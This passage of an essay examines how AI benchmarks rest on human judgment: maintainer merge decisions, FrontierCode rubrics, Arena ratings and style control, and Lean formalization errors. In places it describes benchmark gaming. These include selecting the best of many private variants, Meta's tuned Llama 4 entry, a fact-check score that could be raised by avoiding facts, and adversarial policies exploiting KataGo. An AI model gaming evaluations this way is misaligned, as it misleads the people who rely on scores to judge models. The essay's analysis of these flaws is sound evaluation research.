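About 42% of the models' patches failed the tests. If maintainers would have merged 19% of those, METR's adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. To close the gap, they would have to merge just under 40% of the failed patches. That is roughly the share of passing patches they accepted, so passing the tests would then be unrelated to whether a maintainer wants the patch.

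Repairing the tests could even widen the gap. Suppose fairer tests passed another 10% of all patches and maintainers accepted 40% of these. The test score would rise by ten percentage points, but the adjusted maintainers' score by only about six.

### A single attempt by older models

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models, and its newest model is now more than a year old.

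The maintainers' standards may also change. METR expects that projects could review code differently once AI agents write and check more of it. In the pilot, METR suggested that documentation and formatting might matter less if AI systems maintain the code, though it considers this somewhat unlikely. If that happened, maintainers could accept a patch they would reject today, even if the code and tests were the same.

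### FrontierCode: turning the review into a rubric

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to automate the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's findings as one reason for building a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task. The first version came out in June 2026, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which came out in October, largely keeps the same method.

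Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The maintainer marks some criteria as *blockers*, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

Many of the criteria are outcome checks. Tests check the patch's behavior, and commands run the project's build and style checks. The grading software also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, and can limit which files a patch may change. Other criteria are judgment checks, in which a language model compares the patch with written instructions on things like readability.

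On complex tasks, a language model can also adapt the tests to the names and wording that the coding model chose. This could prevent false rejections like the one caused by `get_annotation`. But the language model then has to decide which differences are superficial, so even this outcome check depends on judgment.

One task described by Lu and colleagues is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to a program's error output, and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, and that alone gives the patch a score of zero. Another maintainer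 might have merged it and asked for a correction later.

In Cognition's October results, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on FrontierCode 2.0 at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share that clears every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score.

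The same models scored higher on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached 54.6%. The new tasks require larger changes and have 43% more blockers. Either could lower scores, so the drop doesn't show how much harder the programming has become.

Cognition also has a conflict of interest, because it sells a model that it ranks on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. But the new version of the benchmark did not favor Cognition's product. On FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models in Cognition's comparison.

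### Whose standard the rubric records

FrontierCode writes the maintainer's judgment down in advance as a rubric. This has clear advantages over asking a maintainer about each patch, because every model faces the same criteria and the rubric's author has to give a reason for each one. Authors also test their rubrics with a deliberately bad solution, which should fail, and a valid but unusual one, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report a false acceptance rate 81% below that of SWE-Bench Pro, but calculating such a rate still requires someone to decide which patches deserved to pass.

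Lu and colleagues call rubric design "inherently subjective". The rubric's author chooses the blockers and weights, and reasonable people can differ about both. Brand and Denain, for example, counted the unannounced test with negative minutes as a flaw, but FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately includes unstated requirements, which it calls "thoroughness". In one of its examples, the instructions mention a bug in one place, and the model should also find and fix it in similar code nearby. Such a test is unfair if it is meant to measure whether a model can do what the description asks, but useful if it is meant to measure whether the model can work out what the maintainer wants.

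The standard in FrontierCode 2.0 may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's merged code. Correcting these faults improves the reference solutions, but it also shifts the benchmark away from what maintainers do merge and toward what they should merge.

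Outsiders have little chance to examine these choices. When it launched FrontierCode, Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

A rubric also makes disagreement between maintainers harder to see. METR's maintainers refused 15 of the 47 human patches that their projects had merged, so the inconsistency was visible in the results. A fixed set of criteria gives much the same verdict every time, even if another maintainer of the same project would have chosen different blockers. Cognition could measure this disagreement by having a second maintainer of each project mark the blockers independently and counting how many patches change from zero to a passing score. The quality checks that Lu and colleagues describe do not include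 this step.

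## Win rates: who votes, against which opponents, and which entries are counted

Saying which of two answers is better is often easier than deciding whether one is good enough, as a maintainer reviewing a patch must. The website Arena has collected millions of such comparisons of chatbots from the public, and its ranking is among the most widely cited measures of model quality. Each win on Arena is one visitor's judgment, although it looks like an outcome. The site's staff also decide which votes to count, which models to pair and which entries to show on the public list.

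Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The site was later called LMArena before it took its present name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among people who evaluate models, describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

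### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking would use each model's share of wins, but that share depends on the opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model a rating, R, and estimates all the ratings together. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

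This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It equals 50% when the two ratings are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The number 400 comes from chess ratings and only sets the scale. A computer then searches for the ratings that best fit the recorded votes.

Suppose A has a rating of 1400, B of 1300 and C of 1200. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, so A should beat B 64% of the time, and B should beat C equally often. A leads C by 200 points and should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. If B takes part in 100 comparisons, 80 against C and 20 against A, it should win about 58. With 80 against A and 20 against C, it should win about 42. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the difference in opponents and, apart from chance, gives B a rating of 1300 in both cases.

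The method assumes that the recorded comparisons are representative, that strength is transitive (a model that beats B should also beat the models B beats), and that chains of comparisons link all the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out these assumptions in an audit of the site covering two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

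Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had all but stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models named only 47. This can break the chains of comparisons that link models to one another. The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to rare comparisons, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This corrects for uneven numbers of votes, but it cannot replace comparisons that never took place.

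### Whose votes count

Anyone can vote on Arena, so the voters are self-selected. Arena's *FAQ* describes them as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They also choose the questions, so a rating averages over their tastes and needs, which may be quite different from those of a hospital or a law firm.

Arena does not count every vote. In July 2025 it was discarding about 10% of votes because they came from prompts many people had submitted, and almost 4% because the user tried to find out which model was answering. That September it also began to exclude users with statistically unusual voting patterns, on the grounds that their votes were arbitrary. Someone has to judge whether an unusual pattern reflects arbitrary voting or unusual taste.

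In May 2026, Arena added votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These chats contain longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the older votes of this kind, although the models had not changed.

Since July 2026, Arena has used a *reward model* to give new models a provisional score until enough people have voted. The reward model learns from past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. For models released after April 2026, the provisional ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. This is strong evidence that the reward model reproduces voters' preferences, including any preference for answers that merely look good. Alignment researchers also use records of human preferences as reference answers in some experiments, which raises the same question of whether those preferences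 favor answers that merely look good.

### Style control

In August 2024 the research group that ran the site at the time tried to separate what a model says from how it presents it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: an answer's length, and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The extended model is

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

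Here β is a model's rating on a different scale, each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how much that difference affects the vote. The differences are relative, so 40 words against 20 is a large difference in length and 520 against 500 is a small one. If voters prefer long answers whichever model writes them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and the rating reflects the voters' remaining preference for the model's answers.

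Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of 43 rating points and would beat an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time.

The ranking changed considerably, and how it changed depended on which features LMSYS included.

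| Model | Rank without style control | Length only | Formatting only | Length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro rises two places, falls three or stays where it was, depending on the column. All four columns come from the same votes, and further counting cannot show which is right. LMSYS writes that what counts as a confounder, an outside influence that distorts the comparison, is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

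Including a length term in style control means deciding that length as such is not part of quality. Removing the effect of length makes the ranking more accurate when voters skim two equally good answers and choose the one that looks more thorough. But if the longer of two explanations of a proof wins because it includes a step that the other leaves out, style control attributes part of that win to length, even though the voter was rewarding content. LMSYS gives a similar example, in which a model's step-by-step reasoning makes its answer both longer and better.

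Other corrections are less controversial. The votes that Arena added in May 2026 favored the model shown on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its statistical model to correct for each bias. Hardly anyone would argue that appearing on the left makes an answer better, whereas many people want headings in a long answer. Arena has also developed a control for the emotional tone of answers. Its web search ranking returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

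In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checks. Software agents search the web to check claims in a sample of answers, and the answer whose claims are, on average, more likely to be true wins the factual comparison. A weight determines how much these results count relative to votes. As this weight rises, OpenAI and Grok models gain points or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models lose points or stay level.

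The default weight is 25%, which Arena considers enough to keep inaccurate models from reaching the top. An answer with no checkable claims never loses a factual comparison, so a model could do well on this part of the score by avoiding facts. Team A's measure of honesty in the invented example of method X had the same weakness. Arena relies on the human votes to penalize unhelpful answers.

### The best of ten equal entries

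Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores in private. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. A company that tests many variants can publish the best one and withdraw the rest, which raises the published score even if the variants are equally good.

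The size of the effect follows from the *standard error*, which measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance. Suppose ten entries have the same true rating, and their errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve. The chance that one entry scores less than m standard errors too high is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all ten do is Φ(m)¹⁰. Setting this to one half gives

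Φ(m) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, so m ≈ 1.5.

Half the time, the best of the ten entries scores at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average overestimate is 1.54 standard errors for ten entries, 0.56 for two, about 2.0 for 27, and about 2.25 for 50.

With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the best of ten identical entries would score about 17 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two copies of the same Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

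LMArena replied that the 17-point gap between the two copies was ordinary statistical noise and that their confidence intervals overlapped. It was right about the noise, since the gap is only slightly larger than expected for two such copies. But because of that noise, submitting several entries and keeping the best score tends to raise the reported score. Arena has since started to show each model's possible range of ranks, based on the confidence intervals, beside its rank, which makes small differences harder to misread.

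The two sides also disagree about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. The formula supports this objection, since a gain of 100 points from ten entries requires their scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 entries requires only 27.

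LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. This is plausible if the variants are equally good. If a company chooses the best of ten after 1,000 votes each and the winner then receives another 3,000, the votes used to choose it make up only a quarter of its total, so the bias falls from 17 points to about four.

New votes do not remove the whole advantage if the variants differ in how much voters like them. Suppose their true ratings on Arena have a standard deviation of 20 points, in addition to the standard error of 11. The best of ten will then score about 35 points above the average variant. Roughly eight of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes, but the other 27 will remain because voters do prefer that variant. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies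 find their best model. That is reasonable if the claim is about what Arena's voters like. If the claim is about general ability, the company may have selected a variant for its appeal to voters instead, and a rival that entered only one variant had no chance to do the same.

Companies can also train on the conversations they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models on different data mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in the live ranking.

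### Llama 4 and the rules in 2026

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that, according to the fine print, the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimized for conversation. The public could not download that version. The developer Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him.

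The site then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder also cautions that many of the differences in score were marginal. The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to suit human preferences, and promised to update its policies. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that model's comparisons. More votes would not have fixed the experimental model's score, because it was a fair measurement of a model other than the one Meta released.

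The rules have become stricter since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a company that publishes a score before releasing a model to confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. If a company has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena labels the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

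"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has not adopted the first recommendation, which was the most important. Its 2026 rules still let companies test several variants, limited only by the site's capacity, and withdraw a private test before it is complete. Arena reports the results of these tests only to the company, so a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the only variant tested or the best of 27. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a financial interest in good relations with them.

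### When the rules decide who won

Board games avoid many of these problems. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory. The rules determine the winner, but someone still has to choose the opponents.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

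Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 97% corresponds to a rating lead of about 600 points. Someone who knew only these games would conclude that the adversary was far stronger than KataGo. The order could easily reverse against other opponents. If a competent player beats the adversary but loses to KataGo, the three results form a circle, and no set of ratings can represent all of them. Chatbot ratings rest on the same assumption of transitivity.

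KataGo can still be called superhuman if the word means that it beats the best human players in normal play, but the new results refute the claim if it means that no human can reliably beat the program. Every game had a clear winner, but the earlier opponents had not looked for the weakness that the new results exposed.

Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against such opponents to resist the attack. A program defended this way may win nearly all its games against adversaries it has already played and still lose to one trained later.

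## Machine-checked proofs: a correct proof of which statement?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same answer. Of the outcome checks AI researchers use, this one leaves the least to human judgment. But someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim, and even experts get this wrong fairly often.

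### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It has a large library of shared definitions and theorems called Mathlib. A small program called the *kernel* checks each proof, step by step, against fixed rules of logic. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" can be a procedure that takes a proof of "A and B", splits it into its two parts and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the output is a proof of "B and A".

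The kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how a person or a language model found it. A reader doesn't have to follow the argument, but does have to trust the kernel, the axioms that the proof assumes, and the formal statement with all its definitions. This can save a lot of reading. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation into Lean in one recent release means reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

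The kernel and the software around it can have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that could make a search command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Axioms are easier to control, because software can list the ones a proof uses. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements, accepts only Lean's three standard axioms. This rule excludes `sorry`, a placeholder for any missing proof.

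Software cannot determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Epoch AI nevertheless prefers formal proofs for testing models on open conjectures and asks the model to prove either the conjecture or its negation. The alternative was to pose only problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph, that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that this excluded most open problems and produced false acceptances and false rejections.

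### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 from a website that catalogs Paul Erdős's mathematical questions, finding the proof and writing it in Lean within hours. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone got excited.

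The problem is about sums of powers. Choose different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of all their powers, with each entry used at most once. The answer may depend on whether the list includes the zeroth powers, which all equal 1.

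| | The version Aristotle proved | The harder version |
|---|---|---|
| List for 3, 4 and 7 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, … | 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, … |
| Extra condition | None | The chosen numbers have no common factor |
| Numbers below 10 out of reach | None | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 |

With the 1s included, a known result called Brown's criterion gives a short proof. It says that the sums reach every whole number if no entry in the sorted list exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. Take any entry a. For each chosen number d, let dᵉ be its first power that does not come before a in the list. The earlier powers of d then add up to

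1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (a − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the chosen numbers gives a total of at least a − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So a is at most 1 more than the total, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the total can be less than a − 1, and the argument fails.

Erdős stated the problem in three papers. In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that two of them omitted a key hypothesis, and that the resulting weaker problem followed from Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this consequence before Aristotle's proof.

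*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate fault in the Lean statement, which initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use it, so Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, could fairly call the result "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture" on the website. Comparing the Lean code with the website would have revealed the extra hypothesis, but not the one missing from Erdős's own text. Finding the missing hypothesis required knowing his other paper or suspecting that the problem was too easy. The check falsely accepted the result only if the claim was that AI had solved the harder problem.

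### How often formal statements are wrong

Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements from their collection. Half were research problems that had already been solved, and half were simpler supporting statements. They found 14 that did not match the intended mathematics, which they treat as a lower bound. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove, which caps any system's score at 96%. The other three were weaker than intended, so a system might get credit for an easier problem. Mismatches may be more common among the research problems alone, since simple statements are easier to get right.

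The team has also sorted by cause 291 errors that contributors have fixed across the collection. Translation into Lean caused 252 of them (87%). Another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 came from mistakes in the source itself, as happened with problem 124.

One translation error concerned polynomials with odd coefficients. The Lean definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But every polynomial has a coefficient of zero for all powers above its highest, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. For example, 3x² + x + 5 failed because its coefficient of x³ is zero. A theorem that began "if f has odd coefficients" would have been *vacuous*, meaning true whatever its conclusion.

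Vacuity is the most important failure that a successful Lean check can't exclude, according to *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which reports an AI-assisted proof in geometry. The team looked for it by having a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought reachable, or to refute one of the published results the proof relied on. Success would have meant that the formalization was faulty. Firsching and colleagues similarly run DeepMind's AlphaProof on their statements regularly, and the proofs and disproofs it finds mainly expose faulty statements.

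Even careful experts make mistakes when formalizing statements. A team of mathematicians with experience in Lean spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed every statement by hand. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report that AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%). For another seven, the audits found that the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems says that a positive quantity is at most a multiple of log ℓ, which is false for ℓ = 1 because log 1 is zero, so the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

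The team corrected all of this before publishing the statements, and nobody has reported another error since. By 2 October 2026, less than seven weeks after the statements went online, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of them. Those 40 can therefore be proved, but a proved statement could still be weaker than the original theorem.

Browning and colleagues report 511 fixes to 3,604 statements in Formal Conjectures, about one fix for every seven statements. The collection's own figures are 291 fixes and 7,559 statements, or one for every 26. The teams evidently counted different things. Neither ratio is an error rate, because a fix shows only that someone found a mistake.

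Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five older benchmarks and their variants and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that a statement was, for example, false or vacuous. They too warn that the totals overstate the number of distinct faults, because several variants contain the same problems. Many of the findings come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula can look exactly like the textbook's but mean something else. When the team corrected subsets of the problems, they found that faulty statements had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

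A formal statement can also be true and provable but differ from the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a widely used benchmark, discusses a multiple-choice question from an American mathematics competition. The second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and contestants must pick a possible first term from a list. The two possibilities are 2/√3 and −2/√3, but only the negative one is on the list. The Lean version omitted the word "possible" and required a proof that the first term is one of the two values.

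### Verified software that still crashed

Software engineers met the same difficulty earlier. They use proof checkers to show that a program meets a *specification*, a formal description of what it should do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs verified this way, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each coordinate several computers over a network. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers.

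All 16 lay where the verified code met something unverified. Faria (2017), who quotes the paper at length on a system-safety mailing list, lists the locations as the specification, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the operating system. The team spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. If a specification does not require a server to carry out each request at most once, a bank's server could repeat a transfer whenever a message arrives twice and still meet the specification.

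Software also depends on assumptions about the world. A proof about a program may rely on the operating system delivering messages intact. That may be false on the machine that runs the program, and the proof then guarantees nothing about what happens. In a theorem, an assumption such as "let ℓ be at least 2" only limits the cases that the theorem covers. Pure mathematics therefore avoids this second problem, so it is a more favorable case for proof checkers than most of engineering.

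### Proofs of statements fixed in advance

Several of the most important AI proofs of 2026 settled conjectures whose statements mathematicians had long agreed on, so there was much less doubt about what AI had proved.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps F that turn a list of n complex numbers into another such list using only polynomials. The *Jacobian determinant* of F measures how the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, F has an inverse that is also polynomial. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of Claude Fable:

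F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse, because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

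The Jacobian conjecture leaves little to interpret, since stating it requires only polynomials, a determinant and an inverse. Formal Conjectures already contained a Lean version, and a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the counterexample in Isabelle, a different proof checker, so the result does not depend on Lean being free of bugs.

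The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, holds that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version the next day. Nobody can check this proof in a few lines of algebra, so the kernel matters much more. Comparing the Lean statement with Sogge's also takes more expertise. Browning and colleagues found that papers in some fields leave conventions unstated, such as which definition of the Fourier transform they use. But specialists have worked with Sogge's conjecture for 35 years and know what should follow from it, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little space a turning needle needs. A formal version that was too weak would probably not imply these consequences.

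Even a precise statement whose wording was settled long ago may be narrower than its popular name suggests. OpenAI also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes two of them. OpenAI's Lean version uses the statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical adaptations. Both proved alternatives allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so they do not by themselves answer whether solutions can break down without one.

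Fixing the statement in advance also prevents whoever wants credit for the proof from choosing the statement. But this works only if Lean has the necessary definitions. Browning and colleagues considered 207 *Annals* papers, rated 74 of them in the two hardest of five classes, and formalized none of those 74.

### Importance and understanding

A proof checker can't determine whether a result is worth having. If the problem is to find which numbers have some property, a solver could answer "the set of numbers with that property" and prove the answer correct in one step. Firsching and colleagues therefore leave it to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about mathematics, to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

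A correct proof also doesn't always explain why something is true. Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the explicit formula looks like "a massive miracle", because well over a thousand coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant. He then rebuilds the example from a simpler idea. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic one. Multiplying the two factors is therefore a map that sends three inputs to the same output. With the right restrictions, this map becomes the counterexample. Tao's explanation didn't make the result more certain, but other mathematicians can reuse the idea.

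OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the October announcement of the local smoothing proof, describes OpenAI's manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups to work on understanding the new results.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 for related reasons. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list shows 1,665 papers.

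STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. They must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the result, its context and its main ideas. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose it. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names.

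Reviewers use the video to judge the authors' understanding, and they have to decide what counts as a good explanation. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require an author to give the talk. A well-rehearsed author could probably still present ideas they understand only superficially, especially since reviewers can't ask questions. The rules also allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected.

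## Faster training and lower loss: baselines and metrics in capabilities research

Most capabilities research relies on measurement rather than proof. A team changes how it trains a language model, measures how well the model then predicts text, and keeps the change if the predictions improve. This measure, called cross-entropy loss, is Carlsmith's main example of number-go-up research. It seems to give objective feedback, since a computer calculates it from the model's probabilities and no maintainer or voter has to judge the result. But a claim of faster training compares a new method with an old one, and someone has to decide how carefully to set up the old method, when to measure and at what scale.

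### Optimizers that promised to halve the cost of training

An *optimizer* is the rule for changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns, after each batch of training text. The usual choice for language models has long been AdamW, which updates each weight w as follows:

w_new = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w.

Here m is a running average of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), and v is a running average of the gradient's square. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the last term pulls every weight toward zero. Before training starts, people choose the learning rate η, which sets the step size, and the weight decay λ. Settings like these are called *hyperparameters*.

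Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, made up more than 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, so a faster optimizer could save a lot of money. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten new optimizers with the speedups their inventors claimed over AdamW, which were 1.4 times for one, 2 times for eight and 3 times for one. Yet few developers of large models had switched from AdamW.

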